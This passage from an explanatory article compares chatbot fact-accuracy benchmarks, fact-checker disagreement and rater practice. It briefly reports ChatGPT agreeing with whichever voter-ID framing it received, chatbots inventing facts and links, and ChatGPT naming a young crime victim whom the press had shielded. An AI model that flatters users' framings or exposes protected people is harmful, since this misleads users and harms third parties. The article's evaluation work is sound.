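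| Sourcing | 14 | Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute |
| Operational | 6 | Perplexity answered a Ukrainian question in Bulgarian |

The detail is useful to a developer because faults that look alike can have different causes. The NATO answer came from an old article, so a fresher search might have fixed it. On the Musk question, Perplexity made an error of reasoning that better searching wouldn't have fixed. It found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's website and treated that as a denial, concluding that "according to" the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made the salute.

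The toolkit acknowledges that its types of fault overlap. ChatGPT once linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. This is both an invented fact and an invented link, so a rater who counted types would record two faults where another recorded one. The list also doesn't rank faults by seriousness. It includes both citing 20 sources when fewer would do and inventing a quotation.

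Some of the operational faults do not involve false claims. In an answer about a Norwegian criminal case, ChatGPT named a young victim whom the country's news outlets had generally not named because of the victim's age. The name was correct, so a fact-check would not have caught the problem. The types work best as labels that raters add after scoring a problem, so that a developer can find all the invented quotations or outdated sources at once.

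### Full Fact's daily questions

A chatbot can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so asking once can give a misleading result. Full Fact built a benchmark, or standard test, in which staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answers and published them in an appendix with the questions and analysis.

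Staff graded the chatbots' answers by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, or the model recognises that it may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the model gives materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.
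- **Civic responsibility:** information on democratically important questions is balanced and doesn't amplify misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Full Fact points out that such mistakes matter most when they concern people's rights or entitlements.

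Several models also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. As an example from outside the benchmark, "Most adults pay for prescriptions" is true in England but false in the other three nations, where prescriptions are free. An answer that doesn't mention the difference will mislead a user in Glasgow, and a rater in London might not notice.

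Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If the government changes a policy in the fifth week, a good model should change its answer, but a model that repeats its old answer for all ten weeks will look perfectly consistent. A rater can therefore judge consistency only over periods when the correct answer stayed the same. Even then, a model may be consistently wrong, which is a good reason to report consistency separately from factuality.

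Repetition also produces many answers without adding subjects. Asking each model the same 22 questions every day for 70 days gives 1,540 answers per model, which is enough to show how often its answers to those questions change but is little help in predicting how it would answer a different question.

### NewsBench

Forum AI instead asked a very large number of questions. In May 2026 it published *Introducing NewsBench*, with results for 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and everyday consumer matters. Forum AI's business is built around evaluations like this one, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI models need them. It tested ChatGPT running on GPT-5.5, and the AI companies have since released newer models.

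Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and others helped to define good answers, but they didn't read every answer that the company describes as "expert-judged". LLM judges graded the answers, after being tuned until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

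These figures count an answer with a small error the same as an answer with a large one. Many of the mistakes on finance were slight, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Gemini made a much worse mistake when it said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

Forum AI also graded neutrality and sources. Almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. In one test, the prompts were "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. About 15% of all answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Claude had the highest average score for source quality despite its 41% error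 rate.

Forum AI reports that an answer about the American midterm elections had a 90% chance of being flawed, meaning that it contained a factual error, leaned towards a party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. It also reports errors in about one in three answers on subjects relevant to voters. If the two figures cover similar questions, more than half of the midterm answers counted as flawed even though they contained no factual errors.

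Some of those answers may have been good. Claude cited a Chinese state newspaper on the American system of government, for which it is a poor source, but such a newspaper is a natural source for the Chinese government's position. The EBU study likewise treats the Kremlin's website as an acceptable source for the Russian government's official view. Under Forum AI's definition of "flawed", an answer fails if it cites such an outlet for any purpose.

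### Why the headline rates can't be compared

Someone who reads that 45% of answers failed in 2025 and 30% in 2026 might think that chatbots had improved by a third. The figures count different things:

| | BBC and EBU | Full Fact | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 common searches, in 14 languages | 22 on facts and civic subjects, repeated daily | 3,136 prompts on news and everyday subjects |
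| Who graded | Journalists | Fact-checkers and data scientists | LLM judges tuned to match experts |
| What counts as a failure | A significant issue on any of five criteria, including a lack of links | A weakness on one of five criteria | Any verifiable factual error |
| Headline result | 45% | Mixed | About 30% |

The same answer can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a chatbot describes a vote in parliament:

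| Answer | BBC and EBU | NewsBench error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct, no links | Fails | Passes |
| Date off by one day, good links | Passes | Fails |

TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reported that around 45% of answers "contain errors", but that figure includes correct answers with poor sourcing. The EBU's published counts allow a fairer comparison with NewsBench. On the general accuracy question, journalists found significant issues in 17% of answers and lesser inaccuracies in another 31%. The error rate is therefore 17% if only significant issues count and 48% if minor errors count too, and NewsBench's 30% falls between the two. Even the 48% isn't directly comparable, because the questions, languages and graders differed.

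The choice of questions also has a large effect on the results. Leaving sourcing aside, the broadcasters found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. The same assistants would have had a higher overall rate if more of the questions had been like the one about the earthquake.

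Counting answers that contain any error also penalises longer answers. If 3% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a 10-claim answer has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and a 30-claim answer has a 60% chance. As with factual precision, shorter answers would improve the score but would probably leave out context. In the EBU study, 23% of Copilot's answers had significant context issues, about twice the rate of the other assistants, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to the answers' brevity.

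### A rubric with four scores

A developer could combine the useful parts of these schemes by keeping four judgements apart:

| Score | What the rater judges | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Each checked claim as worded, at the reference time | Supported; refuted; conflicting evidence; not enough information |
| Sourcing | The citation for each checked claim | Supports it fully; supports it partly; doesn't support it; could not open; no source |
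| Context | The whole answer, on the assumption that its claims are true | Enough; a useful detail is missing; a missing fact would change the reader's conclusion; can't tell |
| Severity | Each fault found under the other three | Minor; material; could cause serious harm; can't tell |

The rater judges context as though the claims were true, so that one false claim doesn't lower two scores. A rater who thinks something important is missing has to write down what it is and what false impression the omission leaves. "Needs more context" isn't enough, because almost any answer could have more. In the weather disasters example, the rater would write, "Researchers studied only 29 of the 219, so the reader will think climate change rarely makes disasters worse."

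Severity depends on what would happen if somebody believed the answer. A fault is minor if it would not really change what the reader concludes or does. It is material if it would give them a wrong answer to their question or to something else that matters. The top level is for faults that could plausibly lead to injury, serious financial loss, a loss of legal rights or similar harm. A plausible but wrong dose of a common medicine belongs there. An absurd claim that nobody would act on may be minor, even though PolitiFact might rate it Pants on Fire.

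Here is how a rater might grade four short answers. The middle two come from the EBU study, with the weather sentence in its edited form:

| Answer | Truth | Sourcing | Context | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye isn't a member of the EU; no link | Supported | No source | Enough | Minor |
| Climate change intensified 25 of 219 recorded disasters; link to the research | Supported | Supports it fully | A missing fact changes the conclusion | Material |
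| A bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", written in 2025; link to a 2006 BBC article | Refuted | Supports it fully | Enough | Material |
| A flight leaves at 14:05, when the timetable gives 14:04; link to the timetable | Refuted | Doesn't support it | Enough | Minor |

On a single scale, the second and third answers might both land in the middle. Here the developer can see that one is missing a fact and the other needs a newer source. Under NewsBench's error count, the flight answer would fail and the weather answer might pass, although the weather answer is far more misleading.

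Raters will need a rule for faults that could fall under either truth or context. A sentence whose wording goes beyond the evidence has a truth error, while an accurate sentence that omits a fact that would change the reader's conclusion has a context error. ChatGPT's original sentence about 219 "analyzed" events is therefore refuted, because researchers had analysed only 29, while the edited version is supported but lacks context. "Prescriptions are free in the UK" is also refuted. "Prescriptions are free in Scotland" is supported, but it lacks context as a reply to a user who has said that they live in Leeds, because it leaves out the rule for England.

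The developer should publish how many answers fall at each level of each score, as the EBU did, so that readers can decide whether minor faults should count. A second rater should regrade a sample of answers from every level, including answers with no recorded fault, and the samples should be largest for context and severity.

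## How often checkers disagree, and why

In a presidential debate in October 2016, Donald Trump said that Bill Clinton had faced impeachment, lost his law licence and paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones, who had sued him for sexual harassment. Politico opened its fact-check by saying that Trump was wrong, because the money was a settlement and not a fine. The New York Times rated the statement "mostly accurate". Both outlets reported the same facts about the impeachment, the suspended licence and the settlement, but they disagreed about how much one wrong word should count.

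*In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016), written for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, describes a case in which checkers disagreed about degree. Checkers can also disagree about selection (which claims to check) and about basic truth (whether a claim is more true than false). Researchers have measured all three kinds of disagreement, and people often quote a result about one as if it were about another. One study of ratings led to the headline "Great, Even Fact-Checkers Can't Agree On What Is True", although the study found no claim that one outlet called entirely true and the other entirely false.

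### Which claims they check

Seven news outlets checked the 2016 debate as it happened or just afterwards. Tucker counted 81 different claims among their fact-checks, and only 24 of those were checked by more than one outlet.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker column and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two outlets on Trump's statements as president. Of the 513 statements PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, 77.4% also appeared in the Post's database.

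The overlap was so much larger mainly because the Post had changed its approach. It set out to log all of President Trump's false or misleading claims, and ended up with 30,573. A collection that size will contain most of what a small one contains. The result also depends on which outlet's total goes at the bottom of the fraction, as a third comparison helps to show. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match fact-checks by PolitiFact and Snopes, an American site that covers internet rumours as well as politics, from January 2016 to August 2022. For Lim's study, the counts below come from an early draft that Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, examined:

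| Comparison | Share of one outlet's checks that the other also covered | The same overlap from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Lim (draft) | 30% of the Post's 240 | 6% of PolitiFact's 1,135 |
| Markowitz and colleagues | 77% of PolitiFact's 513 | About 1% of the Post's 30,573 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6.4% of Snopes's 11,639 | 6.7% of PolitiFact's 10,710 |

Lim's "one in ten" fits these counts if it refers to the two outlets' checks combined, since 142 of those 1,375 checks belonged to a matching pair.

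Other comparisons found limited overlap. Markowitz and colleagues took a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's Trump checks and found that FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them and Snopes 8. During Joe Biden's first 100 days, the Post covered 6 of the 11 statements that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse.

Low overlap limits what the rest of the research can show, though it doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake. Researchers can compare ratings only for claims that two outlets both chose, and those are probably more prominent than average. Agreement on a president's most repeated claims is weak evidence that checkers would agree on an obscure detail in a chatbot's answer.

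Developers can remove most disagreement about selection by giving all raters the same list of claims.

### How far apart the ratings are

Lim found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the Half True to Mostly False range. The draft's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

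The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to the headline that fact-checkers couldn't agree. When Poynter checked the draft's tables, it found no claim that had received the top rating from one outlet and either of the two lowest from the other. The "opposites" appeared because Lim had put both outlets' ratings on five-point scales and then separated the top three ratings from the bottom two. PolitiFact's Half True and the Post's Two Pinocchios fell just above the cut, while Mostly False and Three Pinocchios fell just below it. At least seven of the conflicts were between neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Post's column, said the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was "fuzzy".

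An invented example shows how much the cut matters. Two raters grade 100 claims on a four-point scale and never differ by more than one point:

| | B: true | B: half true | B: mostly false | B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A: half true | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| A: mostly false | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| A: false | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 |

They agree well about "true" and "false" but can hardly tell "half true" from "mostly false". A researcher could group the same grades in several ways:

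| Grouping | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four labels separate | 76% | 0.67 |
| Cut in the middle (true and half true against mostly false and false) | 84% | 0.67 |
| Half true and mostly false merged into one label | 92% | 0.88 |

Cutting the scale in the middle raises raw agreement but does not change kappa, because the cut falls where the raters are least reliable. Merging the two labels they confuse raises both figures. Another option is to keep all four labels and use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement according to how many points apart the ratings are. With equal steps between labels, weighted kappa is 0.81 here. Ordinary kappa penalises a one-point difference as much as "true" against "false", so it can make sensible raters look worse than they are.

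Markowitz and colleagues calculated a correlation without cutting the scale. A correlation is 1 if one outlet's ratings rise exactly in line with the other's and 0 if there is no such relation. The correlation was 0.45 for the 109 statements that both outlets rated. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the spread of Pinocchios for its Half True statements looked random. Most ratings that differed were one category apart, and only six were two apart.

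The 0.45 probably understates how well the outlets agree across the whole scale. The comparison included only statements in which both had found some fault, and leaving out the clearly true ones removes an easy source of agreement. Height and weight would likewise be less closely correlated among basketball players than in the general population.

### Whether a claim is basically true

Lee and colleagues found that 749 of Snopes's claims had a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of them and different ratings to 228, or 30.4%. The researchers then read the 228 cases and sorted them by cause:

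| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but made different factual assertions | 57 |
| Snopes said "unproven" and PolitiFact said "false", having checked at a different time | 13 |
| The sites contradicted each other | 1 |

This is where the figure of one true conflict in 749 claims comes from. It is a fair count of direct contradictions, but it understates how often two checkers would rate a claim differently. The 57 pairs with different assertions weren't matches, so removing them from the total leaves 692. The 59 differences of focus were different ratings of essentially the same claim. Adding the contradiction makes 60 out of 692, or 8.7%. That is close to what Tucker found in the debate, where outlets disagreed on 3 of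 the 24 claims that more than one of them had checked.

Markowitz and colleagues also reported nearly complete agreement on basic truth, with one possible conflict in 64 statements. PolitiFact had rated all 64 True or Mostly True, and a search for the same wording found only one in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. This is a weak test, because a statement could be missing from the database without the Post having judged it true. Their comparison with FactCheck.org and Snopes is better evidence and showed no disagreement about truth, but it covered only 21 different statements, since FactCheck.org had also checked all eight of the Snopes ones. With a sample that small, the real rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 13%.

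The most reassuring figures come from campaign advertising. Amazeen, who defended fact-checking partly by pointing to such consistency, studied adverts from the 2008 and 2012 American presidential campaigns. For the same two campaigns, the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 150 claims checked by at least two of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post. Agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of outlets. But Amazeen's research treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so two outlets counted as agreeing even if one found a minor slip and the other an outright falsehood. Amazeen told Poynter that this was deliberate, because the Post's One Pinocchio doesn't consistently correspond to PolitiFact's Mostly True.

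Lim's kappa and Amazeen's percentages can therefore both be right. Two outlets could nearly always agree that an advert contains an inaccuracy but often disagree about how inaccurate the advert is.

The choice of subject explains another apparent clash. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) found substantial differences between three fact-checking sites on climate change, racism and the national debt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists and disagreed about the debt, while only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Measurements can settle whether the climate is warming, but the consequences of a national debt depend on forecasts and disputed economic theories, so checkers are more likely to differ about the debt even if they are equally careful.

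### Why the same claim gets different ratings

Some apparent disagreements are between verdicts on different claims. Snopes rated "Five people died during the Jan. 6, 2021, U.S. Capitol riot" true, and PolitiFact rated a claim that only one person died that day false. Lee and colleagues' software matched the two claims because they share a subject and most of their words, but both verdicts can be correct. A similar problem can arise in AI grading if raters split an answer into claims themselves and one rater drops the word "only".

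Other disagreements arise because checkers publish on different dates. On 9 April 2021, Snopes labelled as unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before a heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact called the rumour false and mentioned that Snopes had found it unproven at the time. Neither site necessarily made a mistake, since new evidence can settle a claim that was unproven a few days earlier.

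Checkers may also use different evidence. In the 2016 debate, Trump said that Hillary Clinton had deleted 33,000 emails after getting a subpoena. The deletion did come after the subpoena, but Politico called the claim misleading because Clinton had given the instruction to erase the emails in late 2014, before the subpoena. The Times rated the claim "mostly true" and didn't mention the earlier instruction. PolitiFact rated it Half True. A reader who knew only that the deletion followed the subpoena would probably agree with the Times, but the date of the instruction makes Politico's verdict easier to understand.

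The one contradiction in Lee and colleagues' comparison concerned a 2014 column by Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" caught taking part in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact later checked a claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to them and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact argued that the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False. More research into voter fraud wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because it was about the meaning of a word.

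When a statement is partly right, checkers have to decide how much the right part counts. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise in 2022, because their salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The disagreement over Clinton's "fine" was of the same sort.

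Finally, checkers can draw the boundaries between ratings in different places. Trump once said, "I've won awards on environmental protection". The Post gave this four Pinocchios, its rating for the worst falsehoods. PolitiFact rated it Half True, because Trump had once won a personal award for giving away land in New York State that had been meant for a golf course. An exaggeration with a small factual basis could reasonably get several ratings on either scale, and neither outlet defines how small the basis has to be before the claim is simply false.

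A developer can remove several of these causes before grading begins by giving all raters the same wording, reference time, cut-off date for evidence and labels. This would rule out the reasons behind 168 of the 228 differences between Snopes and PolitiFact. Raters can still find different evidence, read an ambiguous word differently, or be stricter than one another.

### How raters disagree about AI answers

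Those remaining causes also appear in studies of model grading. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three university students graded 786 short facts from biographies written by language models. After 40 minutes of training and 50 practice examples, they used the whole internet to judge whether each fact was supported or unsupported. All three agreed on 685 facts, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.77 overall. One student dissented on each of the other 101 facts, so only about 4% of all the labels went against the majority.

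The researchers then reviewed 50 of the disagreements:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different strictness | 35% | Whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it, despite economic strain |
| Subjective or ambiguous statement | 26% | Whether an actor who modelled at a fashion event "showcased his appeal in the fashion industry" |
| Annotation mistake | 24% | An annotator missed an actor's Konex Award, which isn't stated on his Wikipedia page |
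| Different interpretation of the facts | 15% | Whether "City of Men" is a television series, when a film has the same name |

Only about a quarter of the disagreements reviewed came from mistakes that more careful work would have prevented. If the same share applies to all 101 disagreements, mistakes explain disagreement on about 24 of the 786 facts, or 3%. That figure excludes facts on which all three students made the same mistake, because the review covered only disagreements. Sorting the disagreements by cause was also a matter of judgement, and the line between strictness and ambiguity is unclear.

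In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had a language model answer 20 questions about news stories, such as the long-term effects of higher interest rates, and extracted 560 claims from the answers. These claims were harder to check than short biographical facts. Four freelance annotators compared each claim with nine or ten news articles, and one of the researchers labelled the claims as a fifth annotator. Agreement among the five, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.49.

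The form had a column for uncertainty, separate from the verdict. Annotators could tick it for any reason, including doubt about what the claim meant or whether the evidence was strong enough, and were told they wouldn't lose anything by doing so. Alpha was 0.68 where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 where at least one person did. An earlier dataset, AmbiFC, showed the same pattern, with an alpha of 0.55 for passages where annotators were certain and 0.21 where they weren't.

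The annotators' doubts were therefore informative, but they can't be the whole explanation, since an alpha of 0.68 still leaves many disagreements among people who all felt sure. At least one of the five annotators was uncertain about 44% of the claims, which would be a lot for a developer to send to an expert.

The students who labeled biographies had two labels to choose from, while the news annotators had five and had to read much longer texts to find the evidence. The gap between their agreement figures, 0.77 for biographies and 0.49 for news answers, therefore doesn't show that the students were better annotators. Agreement is easier still when people are given the evidence, as in JSFactCheckBench, where agreement on factuality was 94%. An agreement figure is of little use without a description of what the raters had to do themselves.

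### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

A critic could accept all these figures and still say that agreement proves very little. Uscinski (2015) made this objection to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, arguing that if fact-checkers share a political outlook, their biases could explain their agreement just as easily as their common access to the truth.

When two raters give opposite verdicts on a claim that has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. If that happens with 10% of claims, their average error rate must be at least 5%. Their agreement on the other claims doesn't set a maximum error rate, because both may be wrong about any number of those. Fact-checkers also read each other's work, as PolitiFact did in the DMX case, so matching verdicts aren't always independent.

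Markowitz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by checking ten of the statements themselves without using published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight. For each of the other two, three researchers said "false" and the fourth thought the evidence was too ambiguous to be sure. But the ten came from statements that both outlets had already checked, and the Post's database contained only false and misleading ones, so the researchers could have guessed the likely verdicts.

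In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans matched those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the professionals matched each other. That would be surprising if the professionals agreed only because they shared a political bias. But people on both sides could still make the same errors, such as trusting the same mistaken news report.

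So the objection defeats the argument that fact-checkers must be right because they agree, but it doesn't show that they are biased. To test for bias, a developer has to compare their verdicts with something other than the verdicts of similar checkers. For example, the developer could take two claims that the same official table supports equally well, one flattering to the government and the other to the opposition, and mix them into the raters' ordinary work. If the raters unanimously mark the first "supported" and the second "not enough information", their verdicts will show bias despite their perfect agreement. The same test works on LLM judges, which may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

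### What a rubric should do with disagreement

Before measuring disagreement on the rubric's own scales, a developer should have two raters grade the same few hundred answers and count which labels they confuse. If they often disagree on whether severity is "minor" or "material", clearer definitions and examples may solve the problem. If they still confuse the two, the developer should merge those labels instead of cutting the scale at its midpoint. The developer should then check whether merging helped by using kappa rather than raw agreement, because merging labels can't lower raw agreement.

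Some labels should stay separate even if raters confuse them, because they call for different responses. A refuted claim needs correcting, while one with not enough information may only need a source. Developers can merge detailed labels later, but they can't recover a distinction that raters never recorded. In a good compromise, the *VeriTrail* study had annotators label refuted claims and insufficient evidence separately, then merged the two labels when scoring its software.

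The form also needs a box for the rater's uncertainty, separate from the verdict "not enough information". A rater can be quite sure that the available evidence doesn't settle a claim, or can choose "supported" while doubting whether the source refers to the same year as the claim. The rater should briefly note whether the doubt concerns the meaning of the claim, the evidence or the rubric, so that the developer knows whether to rewrite the claim, search again or change a definition.

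When raters disagree about a claim, a developer usually uses the majority vote as the gold label, the verdict treated as correct when scoring a judge or a model. This hides real ambiguity. Suppose five raters split three to two over whether Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. An LLM judge that gives the minority answer loses as many points as if it had gotten a king's name wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest also recording the spread of labels. The judge could then receive 0.6 points for the majority answer and 0.4 for the other. A simpler approach is to report the judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed claims.

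A split vote doesn't prove that a claim is ambiguous. If three raters each make a random mistake on 4% of clear claims, they will split on about 12% of them. Zhao and colleagues' students split on a similar share, 13%, but the review found that most of those disagreements weren't mistakes. Someone has to read the raters' reasons to tell whether a split came from a mistake. If two of five raters fail to find an actor's award, it would be wrong to record a 40% chance that the actor never won one.

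Reading the reasons takes much less time than researching each claim again, and it lets the developer reserve adjudication, in which a senior checker decides on the final label, for disagreements that it can resolve:

| Why the raters differ | What to do |
|---|---|
| One missed evidence or misapplied the rubric | Adjudicate, and correct the label |
| They read the claim in different ways | Write out each reading and label it separately |
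| They agree on the evidence but differ in strictness | Keep the spread, and revise the definition if the same dispute keeps returning |
| They chose neighbouring levels of severity | Keep both, unless one of the levels is "could cause serious harm" |

Main claims and potentially harmful ones should be an exception. If raters disagree about the safe dose of a medicine, the developer needs a decision and should pay an expert to make it. For the Carson claim, though, an adjudicator could only choose one reading of "anyone", which would make the dataset look more certain than the evidence allows.

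Adjudication also gives one person a lot of influence. In the *VeriTrail* study, the majority label became final for 81% of claims. For the rest, the researchers used the label of the fifth annotator, who was one of the paper's authors. They did so because the claim needed evidence that the other annotators hadn't seen, there was no majority, or the others had missed something or misapplied the instructions. These reasons are sensible, but nearly one gold label in five came from a single person. A second adjudicator could decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first one's answers.

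The developer should keep every rater's original label and calculate agreement from those. Adjudication leaves each claim with one label, which hides the disagreement, so a kappa calculated then would measure only how thoroughly the adjudicator had resolved the disagreements.

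## Choosing, training and supervising raters

A rater has to know how to investigate an unfamiliar source and understand the subject well enough to read the evidence. Many people can do only one. Some of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study, all with doctorates, couldn't find out who was behind a website. Specialists can also fail on their own subjects, as *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found when PhD students checked AI-written reports in their fields. People can learn to investigate sources, although short lessons have uneven results. Learning a subject takes years, so a developer has to hire people who already know it.

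### How newsrooms train and supervise

Magazine checkers mostly learn on the job, from editors and more experienced colleagues. Before their main study, Allen and colleagues gave a short version of this training to three freelance fact-checkers, who already had over 2,000 hours of fact-checking experience between them. Each checker spent up to 30 minutes on each of 20 trial articles, then received individual feedback and discussed the larger disagreements with the researchers. The discussions revealed reasoned differences of opinion and little carelessness. Even so, all three chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the study's 207 articles. Feedback can clear up misunderstandings, but careful raters can still disagree afterward about what counts as misleading.

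Supervision continues after training. At Full Fact a second person reads the checker's work, and at PolitiFact editors vote on the rating. Checkers can also phone specialists for help. After publication, readers and the people being checked can complain, and the IFCN code requires organisations to correct mistakes openly.

A newsroom also learns from complaints which mistakes got past everyone. Users don't see the labels that raters give to AI answers, so nobody complains when a label is wrong. Raters will learn about their mistakes only if the developer pays someone to look for them.

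### Who rates AI answers

Developers often hire raters through agencies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them are well educated but may not know the subject of the answers they rate.

Raters' working conditions can discourage careful checking. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a tech workers' union and an advocacy group, lists time pressure, inadequate training, unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among American data workers' problems. Both groups campaign for better conditions, so they may emphasize the worst cases. But a rater who loses money by spending longer on an answer has a reason to hurry.

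Some raters have handed the work to AI. In September 2026, OpenAI removed contractors from projects after discovering that they had used AI to review ChatGPT's answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. The news site 404 Media, which spoke to three contractors, first reported the story. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 people and audit them for such shortcuts. If a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the developer is paying for human judgement but getting a model's output, which may repeat the mistakes of the model being rated.

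*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), a study from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Cohere, includes one detailed set of published instructions for raters. Raters looked for seven kinds of error, each defined in a sentence or two, in two answers at a time, and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair, and the median rater made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. By contrast, journalists in the EBU study said that checking one answer could take several hours.

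### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find. They had language models write summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of the models received a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Paid members of the public marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves:

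| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to the public | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Excluding answers in which the model refused to help, raters reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the hesitant answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in the authoritative ones. They also got the order backwards, so a developer who relied on their labels would have concluded that the authoritative answers were the most accurate, when the researchers found the most errors in them.

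The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their own three rates are rough, and they admit their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

Inattention doesn't explain it either. An earlier experiment in the same paper included answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored them lower over 97% of the time. Raters also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts. A rater can therefore pass this kind of attention check without checking any facts.

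Like tone, an answer's density and number of references can mislead raters. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also merged separate criteria into a few general impressions.

Splitting an answer into plainly worded claims should help, because the rater then sees "the network opened in 1998" without the confident paragraph around it. Hosking and colleagues didn't test this, and the rater would still need the full answer to judge each claim in context.

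### Why a crowd can do well and a search can do harm

For their 2021 study, Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles from the headline and opening lines alone, spending about 36 seconds on each, while the three fact-checkers researched the articles in detail. Facebook supplied the articles, many of which its software had flagged as possibly misleading.

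The average rating of eight people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and with 22 people the correlation was 0.66. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, so the crowd seems to have done as well as a professional.

That comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is steadier than any one fact-checker's rating and so is easier to match. If the fact-checkers' errors were unrelated, a fourth of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. The crowd's result is still impressive for so little work, and ten ratings cost only about $0.90 per article. But individual members of the crowd were often wrong, so the result doesn't support having one untrained rater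 grade each answer.

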